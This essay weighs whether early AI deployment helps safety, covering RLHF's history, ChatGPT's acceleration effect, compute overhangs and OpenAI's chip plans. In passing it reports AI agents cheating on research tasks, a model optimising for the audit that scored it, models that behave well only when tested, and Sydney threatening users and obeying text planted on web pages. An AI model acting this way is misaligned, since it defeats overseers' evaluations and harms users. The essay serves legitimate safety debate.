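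In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging for plans in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. However, the two models were almost equally capable, and Sonnet 5 optimised directly for the audit used to score its work. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement lasts through long training on other tasks.

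### What each lesson required

| Lesson | Needed a leading model? | Needed wide release? |
|---|---|---|
| Debate and similar methods need models much larger than expected | Yes | No |
| Training on users' approval can produce flattery | Probably not | No, although OpenAI learned it that way |
| Many people ask chatbots for personal advice | No, only a popular one | Yes |
| Long-running agents fail in ways that short tests miss | Yes | No, limited use by staff was enough |
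| Further training can reduce ten known failures | Only to do the research | No |
| AI agents cheat when they do research | Yes | No |

Only one lesson required wide release, and it was more about people than about the model. Six cases are a small sample, and developers chose which ones to describe, but the cases fit the view that safety research benefits from capable models and benefits much less from releasing them widely.

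### Does society keep up?

Society's need to adapt is a better reason for wide release. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company stopped expecting AGI to arrive as a sudden jump. Developers who expect a jump can practice for it only by treating weak systems with more caution than they need. OpenAI says it did this in 2019, when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. According to the post, people who expected a jump saw ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw it as a chance to learn.

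Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disputes the GPT-2 example. The Decoder reports his argument that OpenAI was already deploying gradually then, since it released a smaller version first and larger ones later. If so, a company can release AI in small steps and still wait a long time between them.

Small steps help only if people have time to respond before the next one. A regulator that needs two years to write a rule learns more from ten small releases in those two years than from one large release at the end, but it gets no more time. OpenAI hopes a gradual transition will bring new regulation and economic adaptation, but both take years, so they depend on the pace of AI progress as well as the size of each step.

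A direct test of whether society has kept pace since 2022 would compare AI capabilities each year with the number of safety researchers, the money spent on safety and the rules that governments enforce. Even the number of researchers is hard to measure, since the share of AI researchers who work on existential safety varies tenfold depending on the definition.

The indirect evidence suggests that safety has lagged. More than two years after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI was still launching updates without testing for flattery, a problem it had discussed internally. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) addresses how alignment can keep up with models that improve ever faster. OpenAI now says it will need AI systems working alongside its researchers to make enough progress on alignment. It also wants an organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary,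 so that safety and society can keep pace. These statements suggest that neither company thinks the gap is closing.

Defenders of gradual deployment can answer that the lag would be worse if the public had never used these systems. That is plausible, but nobody can check it, because there is no comparable world in which chatbots stayed in the laboratory. A full comparison would also have to include the investment that ChatGPT attracted, as well as the attention.

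### Steady progress can still be abrupt

Small steps may still have large consequences. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual in human terms but fast in evolutionary terms, and that industrialisation was faster still. Both were too fast for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI system that needs a large share of the world's chips might find better algorithms and chip designs, which would soon make it possible to run a thousand smarter-than-human systems. The site adds that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about 100 watts. This comparison shows that AI could become far more efficient, but not how quickly that could happen.

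A harmful project, such as an attack on a computer network, might have 50 steps and fail if any one of them fails.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |

Reliability at each step rises by only nine percentage points, but the whole project goes from nearly impossible to more likely than not. People who looked only at completed attacks would see almost nothing until late, then a sudden change. Measuring the separate steps would have given them warning, but that requires real systems. Thresholds therefore make practice harder to learn from, but still useful. Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee example, that AI companies deliberately look for useful abilities and evolution did not, also gives some reason to expect fewer hidden jumps.

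Yudkowsky and Soares also object on grounds that do not depend on thresholds. Developers grow AI systems by adjusting parameters until the behaviour looks right, and nobody knows how to grow one that reliably cares about what its makers want. They argue that building more such systems sooner does not supply the engineering discipline needed to do so.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives mixed evidence that practice makes AI safer. Their agents reduced ten failures by trial and error, mostly with known techniques, which suggests that practice can produce workable methods without a full theory. But these methods improve behaviour in tests, and they would stop working on a model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them. In their experiments on larger models, the researchers guarded against this by rejecting any method that made a model more aware of being evaluated.

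### Work that experience cannot hurry

Soares also argues that alignment needs serial work, and the toy model of the 25-year line of research is his. In his view, many people can observe how current models behave at the same time, but the right concepts for understanding minds come slowly. Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each took years of concentrated thought. Sometimes a new generation has to grow up with a flawed framework before anyone can replace it. Soares expects people to have only a handful of years once early AGI exists, so an influx of talent at that point would add plenty of parallel work, which is not the scarce kind.

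One reply to Soares is that his examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, and that engineers can divide their work much more easily, which is why technology advances quickly in wartime. Soares's side answers that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody can specify what a solution would involve. Christiano thinks it is closer to engineering. In his experience, people can get complicated plans working in small steps with feedback, and he says Yudkowsky often dismisses such plans as too complicated to work.

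Serial limits also apply to capabilities research. Two teams doing the same research achieve almost nothing more than one, as Epoch AI explains, so extra researchers speed up progress only as far as they can divide the work into different useful tasks. If serial limits slow capabilities research as much as alignment research, they are not a particular reason to fear an early start. Soares's worry still applies if developers can reach AGI mainly by scaling up current methods, because capabilities research would then have few serial steps left while alignment research still had many.

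AI systems could shorten some serial work by thinking faster than people do. A system that reasoned ten times as fast might get through 25 years of theory in two and a half. But people would have to trust it with the problem they had not yet solved, and could not easily check its answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They chose failures that benchmarks can measure, and say their results may not extend to research that people find hard to judge.

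### Learning before harm, and without release

Developers often learn from practice only after somebody has been hurt. The usual reply is that early harm is small and that developers can undo it, as OpenAI did in about a day with GPT-4o. But a company cannot recall a model once others have downloaded its parameters, and it cannot undo a break-in at another company. So learning from mistakes gets riskier as AI gets more capable, which is also when Christiano expects the lessons to be most useful.

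OpenAI's safety post says that some future models may carry risks that outweigh their benefits. The company would then probably test them in secure settings. It might also limit them to trusted users, or release tools the AI developed instead of the AI itself. Each of these measures would give up some practice in exchange for safety.

Much research does not need a public release, since developers can share models privately with safety researchers. AI Impacts adds that frightening demonstrations could help prepare society. Developers are also getting better at looking for problems before deployment. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method that searches for categories of user request that reliably make a model act out of character.

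However, studying a model in private removes only the danger from customers. An unreleased model can still reach outside systems and do harm, as agents under test or in training did in the 2026 incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities, and that the company is strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

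Private study also leaves the public dependent on what companies choose to report. If companies describe their failures promptly, people can learn a lot about systems they have never used, and the awareness overhang shrinks without a release. But companies do not always recognize what is worth reporting. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

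## How much did RLHF and ChatGPT speed AI up?

The overhang argument assumes that safety work speeds AI up only a little, or that slower progress later makes up for part of the speed-up. ChatGPT is the main test case. Safety researchers' share of the responsibility for its effect depends on how much RLHF contributed to its success and how soon something else would have had the same effect.

### From backflips to InstructGPT

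Researchers were training agents on human ratings by 2008, according to RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, but harder tasks needed far too much human attention. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found a way to use much less human attention. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model stood in for the person the rest of the time, so people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. Each judgement took three to five seconds, so the 700 comparisons for a robot task took roughly 35 to 60 minutes. One agent learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, though it is hard to write a reward formula for a backflip by hand.

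Applying RLHF to language models took longer. After an unpromising prototype in 2017, Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018, which had to build much of the software it needed. Christiano later took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products.

The first product was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained models of three sizes (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for about 33,000. The final stage, reinforcement learning, used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

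The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. On tasks where the answer should have come only from the text supplied, InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Training the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3.

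An early reaction, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, argued that RLHF should interest even people who care only about capabilities, since it gave equal performance with about 100 times fewer parameters. "Equal performance" is too strong. Contractors compared answers to customers' requests, more than half of which asked for open-ended writing or ideas. A small model that does what the customer asked can easily beat a large one that doesn't. RLHF did not give the small model the large one's knowledge. On some standard tests it made models worse at first, and Ouyang and colleagues had to mix in some of the original training to recover most of the lost performance.

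The InstructGPT paper did, however, conclude that for OpenAI's customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was then more cost-effective than training larger ones. This helps the critics, because a company looking for profit could have read it as a reason to invest in RLHF.

### RLHF or the chat window?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and let anyone use it for free. It said at the time that it had used InstructGPT's methods with a new set of conversations, in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training in early 2022. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reports that, by some estimates, the chatbot had 100 million users in January 2023.

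That month Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments. He saw RLHF as almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so he credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. He said he had been telling people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI, and that the people who thought the research was good had mostly disagreed.

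Christiano thought other differences mattered much more:

- OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users, while the earlier models were tools for software developers.
- It was far easier to get access to.
- Most people had not noticed how good GPT-3 was, or how much the models had improved since.

He expected that a model trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

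The people who built ChatGPT mostly support him on capability. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier models, but ChatGPT was easier to use. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, pointed out that customers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. He also said OpenAI had made the model "more aligned with what humans want to do with it", so he gave some credit to the training as well as the interface. He said the team did not know why ChatGPT had spread so fast.

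Christiano's evidence was a comparison of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, OpenAI trained 002 to imitate human demonstrations and the model's own best answers, and used RLHF for 003. Christiano had seen head-to-head tests in which 003 was only modestly better. Because 002's training included answers that people had rated highly, the comparison shows what reinforcement learning adds to human feedback, not what a developer could do without any feedback.

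The InstructGPT experiment gives a larger figure. About 73% of the time, contractors preferred the RLHF model to a model of the same size trained only to imitate their demonstrations. On the scale that reward models use, where a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred, InstructGPT was about 1.7 points ahead of GPT-3 and 1.0 ahead of the imitation model. Imitation therefore closed about 40% of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and reinforcement learning closed the rest. This assumes that win rates from separate tests fit on one scale, which is only roughly true. Still, 40% is not "nearly as well", and Christiano's claim looks more plausible for the stronger imitation method in 002 than for imitation in general.

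Habryka also argued that RLHF is a more flexible way to control a chatbot, particularly to stop it saying controversial things, which had ruined earlier chatbots. Another commenter suggested that the two methods might differ little in the quality of their good answers and much more in how often they give terrible ones, which largely determine whether a company releases a product. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, gave some support for this when she told Heaven that ChatGPT learned to refuse many requests simply from training on human preferences. OpenAI said imitation might fall short because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but a human demonstrator writes what the human knows. A model that imitates the demonstrator may therefore learn to state things it has no basis for.

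However, the imitation model in the InstructGPT experiment produced the least toxic text of all the models. Its text was also the least popular, perhaps because its answers were very short or broken. Christiano replied that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker.

### What Sydney showed

In early 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine. It sometimes called itself Sydney, and it insulted and threatened some users. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who studies language models, had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka treated it as a natural experiment. If Gwern was right, Habryka argued, Sydney was what a company got after months of work with the next best method, and no one could sell it as a product.

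A participant who had worked with such models disagreed, arguing that Microsoft had simply done the imitation training badly. Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had been trained with RLHF. Habryka thought this explanation was possible but doubted it. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more imitation training and no RLHF, its failures would still be much more catastrophic than ChatGPT's.

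Gwern pointed out another difference. Sydney could search the web, and users planted text on web pages to steer it, which they couldn't do with ChatGPT. He also argued that average scores on ordinary test questions are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when people try hard to make it misbehave. This partly supports Habryka, because the modest gap between 002 and 003 was measured on ordinary tasks.

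Sydney is weak evidence because it differed from ChatGPT in its underlying model, which OpenAI called next-generation, in its access to the web, and perhaps in the quality of its training. The claim that Microsoft left out RLHF was also an outsider's guess. But Sydney does show that a strong model in a chat window could still embarrass the company that released it, so Christiano's explanation of ChatGPT's success, a good model and an easy interface, also needs to include at least competent training.

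### From ten billion dollars to weeks

Habryka guessed that the harm from ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He meant extra spending across the whole industry, much of it inside Google, not the $10 billion deal between Microsoft and OpenAI.

Christiano found this unreasonable at first. He argued that if one product could be responsible for $10 billion, then so could the existence of OpenAI, Google's early caution, GPT-3, good chips and many other things, and these amounts would add up to far more than the actual total. He also thought it mattered how soon the money would have come anyway, so he suggested asking how many dollars ChatGPT had moved forward in time, and how far forward.

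Habryka supported his $10 billion figure with a calculation. He estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside large companies. He guessed that this could vary by about half from year to year, and that new products accounted for half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. His $10 billion was 8% to 20% of the variation due to new products, which seemed modest for what he considered the most successful AI product so far.

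Christiano agreed that a 2 to 5% rise in such a broad total was plausible, and corrected his own objection. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes of $10 billion each would produce that variation, since 100 × 10² = 100². Many things can therefore each have a $10 billion effect without double counting.

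Christiano thought that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, and Habryka thought eight to sixteen. Habryka expected the money ChatGPT attracted to go more directly into building AGI than most AI spending, which he thought made it three to five times as harmful per dollar. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition between companies. Christiano had estimated one to two weeks from the investment alone. Multiplying that by three to five gives three to ten weeks, so Habryka's view of where the money would go accounts for much of the disagreement, and his fear of a race accounts for most of the rest.

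Another commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high. At $300,000 per salary and twice that for equipment, $50 billion would pay for about 55,000 people to work on AI at a single company, when the companies concerned employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people in all. The commenter guessed $50 billion for all the large companies together. A lower total would help Habryka's case if the $10 billion held. If the total were $100 billion, $10 billion would be a 10% rise, which at Christiano's rate would bring AGI forward by about four or five weeks instead of one or two.

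None of these estimates is about RLHF alone. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which makes RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano attributed a small part to it. In a footnote added long after the post, he guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who most accelerated AI, but not the top 10. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020, and shortened timelines by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three and a half years is about four days. He called both figures wild guesses.

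### Who else would have done it?

Christiano's team sped AI up less if others would soon have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano thought that RLHF was certain to come eventually, and that his team developed it before it mattered much commercially. He expected that Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without him, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded.

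Habryka did not accept Schulman as an example. He said Schulman was partly motivated by safety and might have avoided RLHF if convinced that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted examples of companies adopting RLHF without Christiano's influence. He noted that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built the necessary systems by then, except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

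In 2022, OpenAI's rival DeepMind also had a chatbot trained on human feedback, called Sparrow. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reports that DeepMind had decided not to release it for safety reasons, and that Google was testing LaMDA with a limited group. But DeepMind hardly discovered the method independently. The 2017 paper had authors from both OpenAI and DeepMind, including OpenAI's Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Irving had left OpenAI for DeepMind. The three companies using RLHF on language models before ChatGPT's launch all had people who had worked on it with Christiano.

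Because of this overlap, we can't tell from the companies' behaviour how long RLHF would have taken without him. The older literature slightly supports Christiano's view. The 2017 paper cites a dozen earlier attempts to train agents on human ratings or rankings, and presents its main contribution as making the idea work with large neural networks. When many people have already tried an idea on a small scale, someone usually develops it further soon after it has a commercial use.

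Replaceability reduces the benefit of the research as well as its cost. Suppose safety researchers finish a method in year a, others would have finished it in year b, and follow-up research becomes possible only when models are good enough, in year m. The useful head start is then

b − max(a, m),

or zero if that is negative. If a is 2020, b is 2023 and m is 2022, the researchers are three years early but gain only one useful year. Christiano's concession that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF, because most follow-up research worked poorly until models grew, describes a case like this. If m was as late as b, the head start gained nothing, while the commercial effects, large or small, still came early.

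Some benefits did not require better models. Christiano thinks that people learned how to turn a theoretical proposal into a working system, and that his team steered the field away from a collection of cruder fixes and towards a method whose goal developers can adjust. Both claims are reasonable, but these benefits are harder to identify than a research programme that started three years sooner.

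He also thought the critics were attacking the wrong work, because the strongest case that safety researchers had done harm rested on their role in training large language models in the first place. Habryka partly agreed, as he thought the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had attracted more investment than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. If they are right, safety researchers who helped scale up GPT-3 bear more responsibility for any harm than those who taught it to follow instructions.

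### What later events add

In 2022 reinforcement learning was a small last step in training. Two years later Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, still doubted that RLHF could do much more (quoted in Willison 2024). He wrote that the reward model only measures what looks good to people, and that a model trained on it for too long learns to exploit it. He thought nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated large-scale reinforcement learning with a real objective on open-ended problems.

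Since then developers have made large gains by using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, and OpenAI paused this stage of training in 2026 after the Hugging Face break-in. Much of this training rewards answers that a program can check, in mathematics or code for example, so it needs no human preferences. But it needs software and experience for running reinforcement learning on very large language models, and RLHF gave the companies both. Christiano's estimate of a few days, which he based on the period up to 2020, may therefore be too low. Without RLHF, specialists like Schulman would probably have built the same systems for mathematics and code within a year or so, which would limit how far off the estimate is.

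Without ChatGPT or a similar product, growth in the computing power used to train AI would probably have slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with no visible speedup after ChatGPT. But computing power per dollar has risen only about 1.5-fold a year, so the cost of the largest runs has had to rise about 3.4-fold a year, or more than a hundredfold in four years. At that rate, a $10 million run at the end of 2022 corresponds to a run of about $1.3 billion at the end of 2026. Investors might fund the early part of that increase out of curiosity, but they would hardly fund the later part without paying customers, which ChatGPT supplied.

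### An awareness overhang or a race?

Christiano accepted that one could reasonably call the release of ChatGPT a very destructive decision, but he did not accept that it had created $10 billion of investment from nothing. He thought people had badly underestimated language models and would have realized this sooner or later, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

Before launching ChatGPT, OpenAI's staff debated whether to wait and build the chatbot on GPT-4, which was already in development, according to Techyes (2024). They also discussed making a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, until Schulman argued for a general chatbot. The public might have noticed the technology much later if OpenAI had released a narrow tool. Waiting for GPT-4 would have delayed the chatbot by about 15 weeks, since OpenAI released that model on March 14, 2023.

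We can use those 15 weeks to test the two estimates. If the release brought discovery forward by 15 weeks and changed nothing else, the break-even formula for a speed-up applies, where r is the share of those 15 weeks by which timelines permanently shorten.

| How much the release shortened timelines | Share of the 15 weeks not repaid | Worth of a later week needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week (Christiano's low figure) | 7% | 1.1 present weeks |
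| 4 weeks (his high figure) | 27% | 1.4 |
| 8 weeks (Habryka's low figure) | 53% | 2.1 |
| 16 weeks (his high figure) | 107% | no value is enough |

On Christiano's figures, the release was probably good, because he thinks time near the end is worth far more than the break-even value. Habryka's high figure is longer than the 15 weeks, so an early discovery alone cannot explain it. For that figure to be right, either the discovery would otherwise have come much later, or ChatGPT must have permanently sped up the field, as a race might.

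Habryka said that, apart from shorter timelines, his biggest worry about ChatGPT was the number of companies entering the field. He trusted Microsoft and Google less than the existing AGI companies to be careful, and expected regulation to be harder with two such large firms committed to AI. One commenter suggested that regulation could instead be easier, because large firms often welcome rules that they can afford and smaller rivals can't, and because a frightening run of AI products could make the public want regulation.

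ChatGPT closed an awareness overhang and started a race by showing investors and Google's managers what language models could do. An advocate of the overhang argument cannot count informing them as a benefit while treating their reaction as a separate event. The advocate can say that they would have reacted in much the same way to GPT-4 a few months later, which is plausible because Google was already testing LaMDA. By 2026 Amodei was describing American AI companies as rarely more than a few months apart. Habryka feared a field that close together, but ChatGPT's release date can explain only a little of it if GPT-4 would have prompted the same companies to compete.

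## OpenAI's case for short timelines, and its chip building

On February 24, 2023, twelve weeks after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI published a strategy statement by Altman arguing that reaching advanced AI early could be the safer course. A footnote divides the possible futures into four, with short or long timelines and a slow or fast takeoff. Altman wrote that "many of us" at OpenAI think the safest of the four is short timelines with a slow takeoff.

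He preferred short timelines because he thought they would make it easier for developers to coordinate and were more likely to bring a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would give people more time to adapt and to solve the safety problem by experiment. In the same footnote he considered it a gift that AGI seems to need huge amounts of computing power, because the world will then know who is building it. Both the coordination and the slow takeoff therefore depend on computing power staying scarce.

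### Two readings of "less of a compute overhang"

Readers disagreed about what the phrase meant. One pointed out that in 2023 developers could still have spent much more on training. If AGI had arrived then, it would have come from a training run much smaller than the largest someone could have paid for, and its developers could have scaled it up immediately. On this reading, short timelines mean a larger overhang.

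Another reader thought Altman was thinking about the effect of delay. If developers put off work on AGI for ten years, chips would improve so much that AGI could probably run on a small cluster or even a laptop. On this reading, short timelines mean a smaller overhang.

The first reader accepted the argument but found the wording confusing, because developers could reach AGI in ten years either by working on it throughout or by stopping for ten years and then building it almost immediately. Only the second path leaves a decade of chip improvements unused. Altman's phrase makes most sense as a warning against stopping. It is much less helpful for judging whether steady work that takes five years is safer than steady work that takes fifteen.

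Whether a short timeline leaves room for a sudden jump also depends on why it is short. If developers reach AGI early because they raised their spending early, they have little money left for such a jump. If they reach it early because someone found a much better method while training runs were still cheap, investors could pay for a run a hundred times larger, and only the supply of chips would limit it.

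### The fuller case by Hadshar and Lintz

Later in 2023 Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz wrote out the strongest version of OpenAI's view that they could construct. Neither worked at OpenAI and neither was fully convinced by it. Their case has four steps:

1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer, because researchers can use each generation of AI to help align the next, and governments usually regulate in response to what they have seen.
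2. Such a takeoff is more likely if AI comes soon. In 2023 a handful of Western companies led the field and most of them acknowledged the danger, while later leaders might be more numerous and less careful. The compute overhang was also plausibly lower than it would be later, when better chips, a flood of capital or the end of a moratorium could suddenly increase the supply.
3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, so it can be worth trading one for the other.
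4. People can get through a slow takeoff safely, because companies can slow down together once tests reveal danger, and AI assistants can help with alignment.

Hadshar and Lintz accepted that long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would be even better, so the case for short timelines depends on the forecast in its second step.

One reader objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because companies can choose only whether to hurry and the rest depends mostly on the technology. The reader then defended hurrying with invented odds of human survival.

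| What the world is like | Odds if companies hurry | Odds if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Technology allows a fast takeoff, and alignment is hard | 0% | 1% |
| Overhangs matter a lot, and alignment is merely tricky | 50% | 5% |

If both worlds are equally likely, hurrying gives a 25% chance and holding back gives 3%. On these estimates, hurrying is better for anyone who gives the second world more than about a 2% chance. Nearly all of this advantage comes from the guess that hurrying improves the odds tenfold when overhangs matter. If it improved them from 5% to 6%, the two choices would be equally good when both worlds are equally likely.

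More careful estimates also depend on many judgments. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* estimates that the future is worth about 30–50% more if AI arrives on medium timelines than on short ones, and 55–90% more than on long ones. Short timelines therefore rank second, which supports OpenAI against people who want a very long delay but not against those who want a moderate one. The analysis also raises a problem for the first step, because war between great powers may be especially likely in the years just before superintelligence, and a longer takeoff would then prolong that danger.

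### Lovely's objection

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. The next day the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that this conflicted with the footnote, in an essay in his newsletter Obsolete titled *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. He argued that someone who fears a surplus of computing power should not try to make computing power abundant.

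Lovely argues that if human-level AI needs close to all the computing power anyone can afford, and going further takes even more, then the supply of chips limits the speed of takeoff. Building more chips would therefore bring AGI sooner and let developers advance faster afterward, leaving people less time both before and after AGI.

He also thought chips were a particularly bad thing to speed up, because cheaper computing makes AI advance "without any necessary increase in understanding". RLHF at least taught researchers something about how to control models. Lovely did not expect Altman to raise $7 trillion, but he noted that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's global spending on chipmaking equipment. He added that if Altman had changed his mind about overhangs, it would be good to hear that.

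Chip scarcity also helps governments. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes the field's dependence on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain as a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain it. Altman called something similar a gift in 2023. Trillions of dollars' worth of new chip factories, perhaps spread over several countries, would probably weaken that leverage.

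### The bottleneck principle

Several readers defended Altman by arguing that faster progress leads to a slower takeoff. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this cannot be true of every kind of progress, and offered two thought experiments.

In one thought experiment, everybody on Earth hibernates for 20 years and then carries on exactly where they left off. AGI comes 20 years later, but takeoff speed is unchanged because chips, methods and money all stopped together. Delay alone therefore does not create an overhang. In a second thought experiment, a century of technical, economic and intellectual progress happens overnight. Extremely powerful AGI exists the next day, after a one-night takeoff, so faster progress alone does not remove an overhang.

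An overhang grows when one input gets ahead of another that AI also needs. Byrnes concluded that anyone who wants to slow takeoff by hurrying AI progress must have in mind some bottleneck between the present and dangerous AI, and should speed up everything except that bottleneck. People who expect AGI to come from scaling up current methods mostly think the bottleneck is chips, so by this reasoning chip production is what they should least want to speed up.

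The invented example with doubling computing power shows how this works. The supply starts at 1 unit and doubles every year, AI is roughly human-level at 64 units and far beyond it at 1,024. Suppose also that nobody can build human-level AI, however many chips they have, until researchers finish the necessary methods in year S. If t(x) is the date at which x units become available, takeoff lasts

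t(1,024) − max(S, t(64)),

or no time at all if that is negative. The table starts from S = 8.

| What changes | Human-level AI | Far beyond | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | year 8 | year 10 | 2 years |
| Researchers finish the methods two years sooner | year 6 | year 10 | 4 years |
| Factories supply twice as many chips | year 8 | year 9 | 1 year |
| Factories supply four times as many chips | year 8 | year 8 | none |
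| Methods two years sooner and four times as many chips | year 6 | year 8 | 2 years |
| Everybody hibernates for 20 years | year 28 | year 30 | 2 years |

In this model, better methods alone give people two more years with human-level AI without making the most powerful systems arrive sooner. Extra chips shorten takeoff, or leave its length unchanged if the methods are ready before the chips are. Speeding up both by two years starts takeoff two years sooner without changing its length, so people only lose time to prepare.

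The case for advancing capabilities early assumes that better methods do not attract money for chips, which is hard to believe after ChatGPT. OpenAI's early products probably sped up progress in methods a good deal and chip building somewhat. Whether that lengthened takeoff depends on how much they sped up one relative to the other.

Chips may not be the bottleneck. Byrnes worries more about a new kind of algorithm that makes AI suddenly much more capable, but even then he would want fewer chips, because whoever found the algorithm would have less computing power to run it on.

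### What defenders of the chip plan replied

An engineer who works on AI chips argued that Lovely was wrong about where the danger lies. Takeoff is dangerous when unused potential builds up and is released all at once, like an avalanche. New AI chips would not build up like this, because companies install them immediately and learn from each somewhat larger system before building the next. Makers also design the chips for particular kinds and sizes of neural network, so a very different superintelligence might not be able to run on them.

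For contrast, the engineer imagined a world in which investors ignore AI for 20 years while the price of computing halves every two or three years. After eight halvings, computing that once cost $7 trillion costs about $27 billion, and someone trains an enormous model almost casually.

Byrnes replied that this was the wrong comparison, because investors were not ignoring AI in 2024 and OpenAI was doing well whether or not Altman built chips. He thought the right comparison was between that situation with the chip plan and without it. He agreed that chips able to run many kinds of algorithm are the worrying ones, but thought that new factories for specialised chips would hardly reduce their number, just as building a hundred car factories to meet the demand for blue cars would be a poor way to get fewer red ones.

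The engineer is right that constant use brings practice, but companies can divert busy chips to training, so constant use does not eliminate the training overhang.

Another participant thought the $7 trillion was largely aspirational, and that whatever part of the plan happened would have happened anyway. If so, the plan did little harm. But a company that excuses its chip buying this way can't claim much credit for shrinking overhangs, since others would presumably have released their models soon anyway.

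The same participant argued that if people already have AI agents protecting their computers and researching biology, the first AGI will find fewer easy ways to gain power. The participant said a society kept by law at an Amish level of technology for thousands of years would have no defence against a small group that secretly built AGI. A sceptic answered that an AGI in the Amish world would have one big computer, while an AGI in a world full of half-clever connected machines would have billions of things to take over.

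This argument for the plan gives the most direct reason to want more chips, because running defensive AI everywhere takes a great many of them. But the same chips could later run an AGI, so the argument depends on defenders staying ahead.

Its advocate also proposed that a shortage of chip factories is an overhang, since an AGI could build them. But factories take years to build, which would give people time to notice. The advocate eventually admitted getting carried away with "the whole 'everything overhang' idea", and would have preferred to spend half of any $7 trillion on research into controllable AI.

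### What OpenAI bought, and what Altman expects now

In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, at a total cost of about $1.4 trillion over the years. He wanted to follow this with a factory that could add a gigawatt every week, which would match the whole commitment in about seven months, though he said this would need more confidence in future models and revenue. The same month, OpenAI marked its 2023 statement as out of date on the company's structure, but not on timelines or overhangs.

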